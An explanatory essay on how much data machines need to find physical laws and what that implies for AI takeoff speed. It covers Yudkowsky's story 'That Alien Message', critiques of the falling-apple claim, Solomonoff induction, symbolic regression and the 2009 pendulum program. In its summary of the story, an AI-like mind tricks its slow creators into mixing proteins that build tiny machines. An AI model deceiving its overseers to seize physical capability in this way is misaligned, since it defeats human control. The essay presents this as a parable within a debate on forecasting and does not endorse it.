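# How much data machines need to discover physical laws, and what this implies for the speed of AI takeoff

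## Why does it matter how much data a machine needs to find a law of nature?

A physical law is a short rule that predicts how things behave across many situations. People have usually found such laws by collecting measurements and looking for a rule that fits them. Since 2009, computer programs have done part of this work, using recordings of pendulums, orbits and other moving things to find equations that physicists already knew. Machine learning researchers call a program data-efficient, or sample-efficient, if it needs few observations for a given result. Data efficiency matters to a dispute about the future of AI because some people who expect advanced AI to transform science very quickly also expect it to learn a great deal from very little data.

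A well-known statement of this expectation is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People treat the changes as binary digits, which fall into groups of 32. After 16,384 digits the pattern begins to repeat approximately, as the rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after about a month and a half. By then people have received a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. That is 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

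After a decade of analysis, two theories of the first grid remain. Either it is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. The second grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid, which arrives another ten years later, contains information about accelerations and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected. To guard against theories that merely fit the numbers, the scientists also show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a grid and check the students' theories against the other 224. In Arthur Frost's animated adaptation (2024), which Yudkowsky reviewed, people work out practically the whole physics of another universe from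 a total of about sixteen million bits.

The story is a parable in which the humans stand for an AI and the senders of the message stand for us. The senders are not very bright, and they are so slow that ten years pass on Earth between frames of their video. Eventually the humans reach the senders' internet, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. Counting from the first language lesson, this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

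### The claim about the apple

Partway through, Yudkowsky broke off to make a claim about our own universe. He said that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. A Bayesian superintelligence is a mind far beyond human ability that assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, so the machine would not yet know that it was true. Yudkowsky added that the first frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

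Measuring an acceleration from video takes at least three frames, because two give only an average speed. An apple released from rest has fallen 4.9 centimetres after a tenth of a second and 19.6 centimetres after two tenths, so it covers 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second. Dividing the difference, 9.8 centimetres, by the square of a tenth of a second gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

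Yudkowsky gave the rest of the reasoning in another essay from the same year, *Changing the Definition of Science*. The machine notices that the distance fallen grows as the square of time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. Because those laws let bodies act on each other across empty space, it looks for an alternative in which influences travel locally. That leads it to a universal speed limit, and then to the thought that general relativity "might be worth testing". Only the first step draws on the apple, while the others rely on a preference for certain kinds of law, so the argument depends on how much the machine can infer from such a preference. One reader objected in the comments under the story that a single image cannot show how a thing would behave under other conditions, and that to learn this one has to drop a rock and compare it with a rock that nobody dropped.

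### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming science and the economy. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast in his book *Superintelligence* if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued for a slow one, and the two debated at length in September 2021. According to a summary of the debate, *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Christiano's side expected investment and AI ability to grow continuously, so the world would already look strange by the time AI matched humans' general ability, while Yudkowsky's side expected a sudden transition.

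A "slow" takeoff would still be fast by historical standards. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times any rate the world economy has sustained. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Even a slow takeoff could leave governments little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress happening in a few years, with new weapons of mass destruction among the possible results.

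### How data efficiency affects the pace

Research consists partly of thinking and partly of waiting for the world to answer. Suppose a project needs *H* months of thought and *N* experiments that must follow one another, each lasting *t* months. If a machine thinks *s* times faster than people do, the project takes

*H*/*s* + *N* × *t* months.

Suppose a hypothetical research project takes people five years, with thirty months of thinking and thirty experiments that take a month each. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the thinking to less than a day, but the experiments would still take thirty months, so the project would finish only twice as fast. If the machine also needed only three experiments, it would finish in about three months, twenty times faster than people. When thinking is this fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on the number of experiments,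 *N*, and the time each one takes, *t*. A machine that needs many experiments is therefore still limited by laboratories, instruments and waiting.

In the 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used that word for the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, and argued against it. Nobody will learn how cells age by reading every existing paper, Kelly argued, because the papers do not contain the necessary measurements, and experiments on living things take months or years no matter who designs them. Kelly also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and objected only to the idea that discoveries would follow within days.

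Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the arithmetic but dispute the size of the terms. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, most of it now spent in the shop. But they hold that a fast thinker can also shorten the time spent on experiments. It can find that old observations already contain the answer, which lowers *N*, or look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, which lowers *t*. It can also run many rough tests side by side, or skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

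Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years. It finished two years early, and better methods and equipment allowed the team to map most of the genome in the last two years. The example shows that people can find a bottleneck and ease it, but the project still took thirteen years, much of it spent building up the methods and equipment needed to go faster.

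The disagreement is largely about how much of the answer existing records already contain, which may vary by field. Other writers see the same obstacle Kelly did. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, lists the need for real-world feedback in real time as one possible cause of a soft, or slow, takeoff. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast AI and robots could expand physical production, suggests that progress in some technologies might not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for running experiments. Few writers on any side give numbers. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI complains that almost nobody tries to estimate how long an AI of stated ability would take to develop a particular technology.

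### Observations, prior structure and computation

A learner can make up for a shortage of observations by starting with more prior structure or by using more computation on the data it has. Prior structure means everything supplied before the data, including the choice of variables, the terms an equation may contain, symmetries, known laws, and knowledge absorbed from text.

A visitor to a town with no posted bus timetable faces the same trade. If the visitor knows nothing about how the buses run, they have to stand at the stop all day and write down every departure. If a resident mentions that the buses leave at equal intervals, two departures in a row, at 8:10 and 8:22, give the timetable for the rest of the day. Now suppose the visitor saw buses only at 8:10, 8:46 and 9:34, and may have missed others in between. The interval has to divide both gaps, 36 and 48 minutes, so in whole minutes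 it must be 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 or 1.

The arithmetic saved the visitor hours of waiting at the bus stop. But it can't narrow the answer further, because all six intervals fit what the visitor saw. To choose 12, the visitor needs another observation or a further assumption, such as that a small town runs no more buses than it has to. And if the resident was wrong about equal intervals, the timetable will be useless however careful the arithmetic is. Computation can only work out what the observations and assumptions already imply.

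The people in *That Alien Message* have few observations, but they already know calculus, vector spaces and the geometry of projections, and a whole planet of them spends ten years on each frame. One reader of Frost's version objected that the story's humans have a universe's worth of computation and can run physical experiments, while an AI has only the hardware that people give it. On the other hand, a real AI with internet access would have the measurements and theories that people have already recorded, not just a few webcam frames.

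Einstein is Yudkowsky's main example of using structure in place of data. In *Einstein's Speed*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein reached general relativity with almost no new measurements of gravity. Einstein used the one relevant anomaly, a small unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury, only as a check at the end. He worked from the character of the known laws of physics and looked for a law of gravity that would match. Yudkowsky still called this induction, because Einstein "just used the data he already had, more effectively".

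Einstein relied on few new measurements, but the laws he started from rested on generations of experiments with magnets, currents, light and falling bodies. A program that finds an equation from fifty measurements may also depend on more than those measurements. Its success may come from what its designers told it beforehand, or from a very long search, and the figure of fifty is hard to interpret without knowing which.

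### Describing motion

Most of the experiments with such programs concern things that move. A trajectory is a record of a system's measured quantities over time. For example, if you throw an apple straight up and note its height every tenth of a second, the list of heights is a trajectory.

The state variables are the smallest set of quantities that determines how the system will move next. For the apple, ignoring air resistance, they are height and velocity. Height alone is not enough, because a rising apple and a falling apple can be at the same height and a moment later be in different places. A swinging pendulum also needs two variables, its angle and the rate at which the angle changes. In a school experiment, the teacher names these quantities in advance. A program that receives only video has to work out from thousands of pixels that two quantities are enough and which two they are.

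A governing equation determines how the state changes. For the apple it has two parts: height *h* changes at a rate equal to the velocity *v*, and velocity falls by 9.8 metres per second every second. In symbols,

d*h*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = −*g*, with *g* = 9.8 metres per second squared.

The school formula for the distance an apple falls from rest, ½*gt*², describes one kind of motion, while the governing equation covers every throw, up or down, given the starting height and velocity. A program can therefore closely fit one recorded fall without having found the law, so a better test is to use throws unlike the ones it learned from.

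A program makes a rediscovery when it recovers a law its makers already knew. Rediscoveries are good experiments because anyone can check the answer, but researchers can easily help the program without meaning to. If they know that a pendulum's equation contains the sine of an angle, they will probably measure the angle, include sines among the possible terms, and stop the search when the right formula turns up. Someone looking for an unknown law has to make the same choices without knowing the answer.

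## How little data could identify a law in principle?

Probability theory limits how fast any learner, however intelligent, can narrow down the possibilities. Even within that limit, a short stream of data could single out one law among billions if the data bear on the law. Most of the dispute about the falling apple is over whether the data meet that condition.

### Evidence in bits

A Bayesian learner revises its probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicted the latest observation. For two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule is

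odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation if A) / P(observation if B).

An observation twice as probable under A as under B doubles the odds in A's favour, which is one bit of evidence. The odds don't change if the observation was equally probable under both, however striking it may look.

Suppose the data arrive as binary digits. Hypotheses holding a share *p* of the remaining probability predict that the next digit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability *p* the digit is 1 and the learner discards a share 1 − *p*. Otherwise it discards a share *p*. On average it discards 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half and reaches that limit only when the probability is evenly split between 1 and 0. *That Alien Message* gives the same limit. A single digit can remove more than half. If nine-tenths of the probability is on 1, a 0 removes that nine-tenths, but a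 0 turns up only one time in ten.

Picking out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones takes about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A clumsy reasoner that discards only a quarter of the remaining probability with each bit would need 73, or about two and a half times as much data. Even a good reasoner needs the 30 bits, and they must be relevant to which hypothesis is true. Repeating a message adds no information, and an observation carries no information about a quantity to which it is statistically unrelated.

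### Solomonoff induction

A real learner does not start with a tidy list of a billion hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of information in programs, proposed using every hypothesis that a computer could express. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its program. Most of the resulting programs do nothing useful, but some print exactly the data seen so far. The starting probability of a string of data *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*. In the notation of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of idealised AI, this is

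ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of each in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. The formula thus favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones.

This scheme limits how many mistakes the predictor can make. Suppose a program *K* bits long produces the whole stream of data. That program alone contributes 2^(−*K*) to the sum, so ξ(*x*) never falls below 2^(−*K*), however long the stream becomes. Each time the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less to the digit that comes next, ξ(*x*) at least halves, so this can happen at most *K* times. If a program of one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, generated everything a machine would ever see, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 8,000 such mistakes in an endless stream. Yudkowsky had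 this standard in mind when he wrote that his fictional physicists, with a decade for each frame, do not begin to approach the theoretical limit.

However, no computer can carry out the scheme. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. Then a second program could run the first and, at each step, print the digit to which the first assigns the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence, but the first program never learns to predict it, so the first program cannot exist. Solomonoff's predictor can have its guarantee only because it is uncomputable.

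Programmers can still approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each candidate program may run. Sterkenburg points out that every such approximation loses the guarantee and goes back to being an ordinary learner, with assumptions that suit some worlds and not others. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large the loss can be. Let η be the number of bits by which a predictor falls short of the ideal, averaged over all possible worlds according to their starting weights. In a world whose law takes *K* bits to write, the predictor's total error can then be on the order of

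*K* + η × 2^*K*.

If η is a thousandth of a bit and *K* is only 30, the second term is about a million. The extra error averaged over worlds is only of order η, so a machine could be almost ideal on average and still do very badly in a world to which it had assigned a low probability.

A second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits. These extra bits stop mattering over a long enough stream, but they may matter a great deal for any particular finite piece of data. According to Sterkenburg, two universal computers can assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by any ratio. The choice of language becomes important when a machine has only a few frames of video and two laws that both fit them.

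### What a webcam records of a falling apple

The apple in the previous section had exact positions. A real webcam might take 30 frames a second and locate the apple to within about 2 millimetres. In the first thirtieth of a second after release the apple falls 5.4 millimetres, and in the next it falls 16.3. As before, the difference between the two gives the acceleration:

*a* = (*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃) / Δ*t*²,

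where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the three measured positions and Δ*t* is the time between frames. If each position has an independent error σ, the errors combine to give

σₐ = √(1 + 4 + 1) × σ / Δ*t*² = 2.45 × 0.002 × 900 ≈ 4.4 metres per second squared.

That is 45 percent of the true value of 9.8. Three frames would show that the apple is probably speeding up, at a rate between about 5 and 14 metres per second squared. They could not show whether that rate is constant, because a parabola can be fitted to any three heights. Testing for constant acceleration takes at least four frames, unless the machine is also given the time at which the apple was at rest.

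Further frames help a great deal at first. When a program fits a parabola to *N* equally spaced frames by least squares, the error in the acceleration is

σₐ = (σ / Δ*t*²) × √(720 / [*N*(*N*² − 1)(*N*² − 4)]).

For fifteen frames this gives an error of 0.056 metres per second squared, or about 0.6 percent. Those frames last just under half a second, in which the apple falls slightly more than a metre. Going from three frames to fifteen cuts the error nearly eightyfold, which adds about six bits. Filming the same fall at a higher frame rate helps much less, because the error then shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of frames, so each doubling of the frame rate adds half a bit.

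So the video can establish that the apple accelerates steadily at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Newton's law of gravity goes much further. It gives the acceleration as *GM*/*r*², where *G* is a constant of nature, *M* is the Earth's mass and *r* is the distance to the Earth's centre. The pull must therefore grow as the apple comes down. Over a fall of height *h* it grows by a fraction

2*h*/*R* = 2 / 6,371,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

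with *R* the radius of the Earth in metres, and this is 3 parts in 10 million for a one-metre fall. By the end of the metre, the growing pull has carried the apple *h*²/(3*R*) further than a constant pull would have, which comes to 52 nanometres. That is about a tenth of the wavelength of visible light, and the camera's error is nearly 40,000 times larger.

General relativity is even harder to identify from the video. Relativistic effects at the Earth's surface are of order *GM*/(*Rc*²), where *c* is the speed of light, or about 7 parts in 10 billion. Constant gravity, Newton's gravity and Einstein's gravity all predict the same video to within the camera's error, so by Bayes' rule the video barely changes the odds among them.

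### A physicist's objections

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that it could not. It takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of a falling apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability.

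titotal concedes that a powerful mind would learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its middle shift further than those near its edge, and a machine could infer from this that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the gains soon shrink, and titotal asks what a 21st frame could add to the first 20. Adding pixels doesn't solve this either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-dark room with the lens cap on records little more than a toy one.

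The most basic objection is that the video lacks the necessary information. Newton's law says that masses attract one another, but two apples dropped side by side move straight down together and show no sign of approaching each other. A machine that had never heard of the Earth could reasonably count this against the law. The attraction between the apples is real but extremely weak. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

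*F* = *Gm*²/*d*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01 / 0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The essay's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹² is more than ten times too low, apparently because titotal did not divide by the mass. The same slip affects the time the apples would take to meet in empty space, which is about thirty hours and not five days. None of this helps the webcam. During a one-metre fall each apple moves about three trillionths of a metre towards the other, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

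By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Filming many falls would not necessarily average this away, because two apples close together change the flow of air around them, and the air might push them towards each other. To measure gravity between objects, an experimenter has to deliberately isolate it from other forces, which filming falling apples does not do. Henry Cavendish managed this in 1798 with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

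Other explanations also fit the fall. The camera might be in an accelerating rocket, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate when nothing stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. Even a machine that thought of such a body could not tell an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube one, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes as it falls.

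However, the rocket example partly works against the sceptic. Einstein started from the observation that someone in a closed room cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. A machine that identified the same ambiguity in the video would have reached one of the ideas that led to general relativity, but it would have no evidence for the theory.

The evidence that did support relativity came from astronomy, and a video of an apple contains none of it. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets leaves 43 arcseconds of that turn per century unexplained. (The essay gives 38, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.) Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and astronomers needed long records to find it. The other classic test was whether starlight grazing the Sun bends by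 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked by photographing stars during an eclipse.

titotal also played a trick on readers, inviting them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and only later revealing that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that confidently derived relativity from them would have been mistaken about where its pictures came from.

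The essay's conclusion still holds with the corrected numbers. Three frames of an apple cannot give a machine with no other knowledge good reason to believe Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's.

### Short laws and long pictures

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim replied that the laws of physics take very little space to write down. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and one reader guessed that a program for general relativity would take less than a kilobyte. Three uncompressed webcam frames, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. If 30 bits can pick one hypothesis out of a billion, 22 million would seem more than enough to identify a one-kilobyte program.

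But almost none of those bits concern gravity. The rest record the apple's colour, the wallpaper behind it and the noise in the sensor. Yudkowsky's supporters therefore looked for clues in the rest of the picture. One commenter on *That Alien Message* listed several that a video of a falling rock might contain. The rock's departure from a perfect parabola depends on the density of the air, its appearance on the planet's chemistry, and the lens flare on the camera. Others suggested inferring the size of air molecules from a blue sky, or working from the behaviour of light to electromagnetism and then towards relativity.

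Some of these clues are better than others. Air resistance shortens an apple's one-metre fall by two or three millimetres, about as much as the camera's error in a single frame, so one fall would barely reveal it, but a few hundred similar falls could show it clearly. Colour is less promising, because a physicist identifies chemical elements by splitting light into hundreds of narrow bands, while a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so no amount of reasoning can recover the original spectrum from them.

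Another reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider relativity, not that it would believe it. But a Solomonoff predictor already considers relativity before the first frame arrives, in the sense that it gives some weight to every computable theory. The claim is interesting only if relativity has a substantial share of the probability. Since the frames do not favour either theory, that share depends on the starting weights, which depend on the length of each theory's program. If the program for relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's law, relativity starts with about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of Newton's law.

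People who work with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity disagree about which is simpler. It seemed obvious to titotal that anyone programming a falling apple would choose Newton's law, or even a constant acceleration. Others answered that this confuses a law that is easy to compute with one that is easy to state, and that a mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations more natural. Solomonoff's weights do not settle the matter. They ignore how long a program takes to run, but they count the code for solving the equations as well as the equations themselves. The choice of programming language can also shift program lengths by any fixed amount, so it could make either theory's program the shorter one. The disagreement is therefore about the prior structure the machine begins with, rather than about data. Yudkowsky's own account of the apple also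 relied on a preference for laws of a certain character.

A program that prints the video must contain more than a law of gravity, however short that law is. It must also specify a planet, a camera pointing in a certain direction, an apple, the lighting, and the code that turns all this into red, green and blue values. Nobody knows how many bits these rules for linking the law to the pixels would take. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought a few megabytes would be enough, which would make the linking rules thousands of times longer than the law. A program with a cruder law and simpler linking rules could then be shorter overall than one with the true physics.

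The apple's heights are a small example of this. Recording a height to the nearest 2 millimetres over a one-metre range takes about nine bits, because there are 500 possibilities. If the program contains the rule of constant acceleration, three heights fix the parabola, and each later frame needs only about two bits to record the small measurement error. The rule saves around 80 bits over the twelve remaining frames, so it is worth including if it takes fewer bits than that to write. Replacing it with the inverse-square law makes the program longer and improves the predictions by at most 52 nanometres, which saves practically no bits. Given only this video, an ideal learner would rightly put most of its probability on constant acceleration.

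### The noise level that hides a formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula, together with its constants, that fits a table of measurements. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, explain that the most probable formula is the one with the shortest description length. This is the number of bits needed to write the formula plus the number needed to write the data for someone who already has the formula. A more elaborate formula takes more bits to write, so it is more probable than a simpler one only if it saves more than that many extra bits in writing the data.

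Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when the true formula wins this contest. They compared it with the most trivial rival, a formula which says that the measured quantity is a constant and all variation is noise. Written in bits, their condition for the true formula to win is

(*N*/2) × log₂(1 + *D*²/*s*²) > *L* + ((*k* − 1)/2) × log₂ *N*.

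Here *N* is the number of measurements, *s* is the typical size of the noise and *D* is the spread of the true formula's own values over the range measured. *L* is the number of extra bits it takes to write the true formula, and *k* is the number of constants in it that the data must fix. The left side is what the formula saves in describing the data, and the right side is what it costs. Solving for the noise gives a threshold

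*S* = *D* / √(2^(2*L*/*N*) × *N*^((*k* − 1)/*N*) − 1).

When the noise is above *S*, the constant is on average a better description than the true formula. No method can then identify the true formula from only the data and the same starting probabilities, however fast the computer. The real limit may be somewhat lower, because a third formula can become a better description than the true one at a noise level below *S*.

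For a formula that takes 30 extra bits to specify and contains three constants, the noise threshold is 0.41 times the formula's own spread with 25 measurements, 1.2 times with 100, and 13 times with 10,000. More data always raises the threshold, so enough measurements can overcome any finite amount of noise. Prior structure also raises it. If the designers narrow the choice beforehand so that the formula takes only 5 extra bits, 25 measurements tolerate noise of 1.2 times the spread, nearly as much as 100 did before, so in this example 25 bits of advance knowledge replace about 75 measurements.

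Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested their threshold with two formulas in two variables, using artificial data sets of 25 to 400 points. They based the starting probabilities on how often operations such as addition or the exponential occur in a collection of real equations. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist searched for the shortest description by changing one piece of a formula at a time. For the first formula, with 100 points, they generated 40 data sets at each noise level. At low noise the true formula always came out best. Once the noise reached about 0.6, another formula came out best for some data sets, and beyond 2 the true one came out best for almost none. The change was abrupt and occurred near the predicted threshold.

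Above the threshold, the program still predicted new measurements about as well as the noise allowed, because the part of the law it had missed was small compared with the noise. When the data are noisy, accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a program has found the law. But as the noise fell, the recovered formula kept getting more accurate, while a small neural network trained on the same points stopped improving below a certain noise level because it could only interpolate between them.

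Past this limit, some search methods fit the noise. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated between 10 and 1,000 points from a straight line and added increasing amounts of noise. The Bayesian program usually found the line, and when the noise was too strong it returned a simpler formula that predicted almost as well. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, also found the line at low noise, but at high noise and with its default settings it produced complicated formulas that fit the noise.

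The same comparison works for two rival laws of gravity if *D* is the difference between their predictions. For the inverse-square law and constant acceleration, *D* is at most 52 nanometres over a one-metre fall, while the camera error is 2 millimetres. Fifteen frames therefore save less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, and saving one bit would take at least two billion measured heights. For gravity and a steadily accelerating rocket, *D* can be zero, in which case no number of frames from inside the room can distinguish them.

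Moving the camera works far better than leaving it running. Gravity is about 0.3 percent weaker in a balloon ten kilometres up. Filming sixty falls there and sixty on the ground, 1,800 frames in all, would reveal the difference at three times its standard error. But the thinner air would slow the apples less, roughly cancelling the effect of the weaker gravity, so the experimenter would have to drop them inside a tube with the air pumped out.

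## Did the 2009 pendulum program start with no knowledge of physics?

In April 2009, Michael Schmidt, a doctoral student in computational biology at Cornell University, and Hod Lipson, an engineering professor there, reported that their computer program had found laws of motion in recordings of real pendulums and sliding masses. They wrote in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) that the program did this "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". In its press release, *Being Isaac Newton* (2009), Cornell imagined Newton letting a supercomputer watch the apples fall. Some of Yudkowsky's readers took the result as a proof of concept for *That Alien Message*.

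The program recovered known laws from noisy measurements, but its designers chose the variables, the mathematical functions and the recordings, and a person picked each law from a short list. Two critics later proved that the scoring rule could not have worked as published, and argued that the rule the program probably used included some knowledge of physics.

### From a swinging arm to a table of numbers

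The apparatus came from undergraduate teaching. One device was an air track, which uses a cushion of air to remove most of the friction. It carried either one mass between two springs or two masses joined by three springs. The others were a pendulum and a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. At high energy a double pendulum is chaotic, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different motions.

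The researchers attached infrared markers to each device, and motion-tracking cameras recorded each marker's position in three dimensions. For the double pendulum, the researchers projected these positions onto the plane of the swing and calculated the angle of each arm. Whenever the lower arm passed behind the upper one, its markers were hidden from nearly all the cameras, so the researchers removed those moments and left gaps in the data.

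They then needed velocities. Small errors in position become large errors in its rate of change, as with the webcam's apple, so they used Loess smoothing, which fits a short, simple curve to each sample and its nearest neighbours. The height of the curve replaces the measured value, and its slope gives the velocity.

### Evolving a formula

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, traces the approach to genetic programming, which Cramer invented in 1985 and Koza popularised. The computer creates many random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and makes new ones by altering them and combining their parts.

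Schmidt and Lipson stored each formula as a list of up to 128 steps. A step could load a variable or a constant, add, subtract or multiply earlier results, or take a sine or cosine. Their program kept 2,048 formulas at a time, 64 on each of 32 processor cores. A mutation changed a single step, and a crossover joined the beginning of one list to the end of another. About every thousand generations, the program shuffled formulas between cores to keep the groups from all filling up with similar formulas. To save time, it usually scored a formula on 128 selected samples instead of the whole recording.

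In one run the target was the equation of an ellipse, and the ancestor of the winning formula was *x* + *x* − *c* − *y*, which is a straight line. Thirteen changes later it had become *y*² + *cx*², the correct form. Late in the run the formula contained the expression (*x* + *y* − sin *x*) × *y*. A mutation replaced sin *x* with *x*, which cancelled the other *x* and left *y*². This mutation was an accident, but it could happen only because the earlier formulas had scored well enough to survive.

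### Scoring by ratios of derivatives

Schmidt and Lipson were looking for a conserved quantity, a combination of the variables, such as energy, that keeps the same value as the system moves. But infinitely many identities, such as sin²*θ* + cos²*θ* = 1, also give expressions that stay constant, whatever the system does. In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2010) report that when they rewarded formulas only for staying constant, the search settled almost at once on *x* − *x*. When they added a test to remove expressions that simplify to zero, the search found more elaborate expressions equal to zero that the test missed.

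Their solution was to make each formula predict how one variable changes relative to another. For a pendulum one metre long with angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*, the correct conserved quantity is

*f* = *ω*² − 19.6 cos *θ*,

which is proportional to the energy. If *f* stays constant while *θ* and *ω* change, calculus gives the ratio of their changes:

d*ω*/d*θ* = −(∂*f*/∂*θ*) / (∂*f*/∂*ω*) = −19.6 sin *θ* / (2*ω*),

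where ∂*f*/∂*θ* is the rate at which *f* changes with *θ* when *ω* is held fixed. At an angle of 30 degrees and 2 radians per second this gives −2.45. The recording gives the same ratio independently. Gravity is slowing the pendulum by 4.9 radians per second squared, its angle is growing by 2 radians per second, and −4.9 divided by 2 is −2.45. The wrong formula *ω*² + *θ*² would predict −0.26. And sin²*θ* + cos²*θ* predicts nothing, because both of its derivatives are zero.

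The score is the average mismatch over all *N* samples, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

score = −(1/*N*) Σ log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|).

The logarithm keeps a few samples from dominating the score, because the ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. On simulated points from a circle, this score led to the right equation in all 20 trials, each in under a minute. The earlier scores failed in 20 trials of an hour each.

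### Choosing from the list

At the end of a run, the program returned about ten formulas, each the most accurate it had found at its length, as measured on samples withheld from the search. Plotting their accuracy against length gives a trade-off curve called a Pareto front. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumps when the formula reaches 32 pieces. Formulas nearly twice as long are only slightly more accurate, and they tend to consist of the correct law plus many small terms that fit the noise.

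A person then chose a formula from the list. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the formula at the jump was an exact law in all their experiments, so a simple rule might have replaced the person. But they were rediscovering known laws, so they could recognise the right formula.

| System | Samples | Variables supplied | Time on 32 cores | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mass on springs | 870 | position, velocity | about 10 minutes | energy |
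| Two masses on springs | 495 | two positions, two velocities | 1 to 2 hours | energy |
| Pendulum | 556 | angle, angular velocity | about 15 minutes | energy |
| Double pendulum | 1,520 | two angles, two angular velocities | 30 to 40 hours | energy |

For the double pendulum, this comes to roughly 1,000 to 1,300 core-hours. Noise accounted for much of the computing time. Simulated, noise-free recordings of the double pendulum and of the two masses took about a tenth as much, although they were also longer, with 2,516 samples for the double pendulum.

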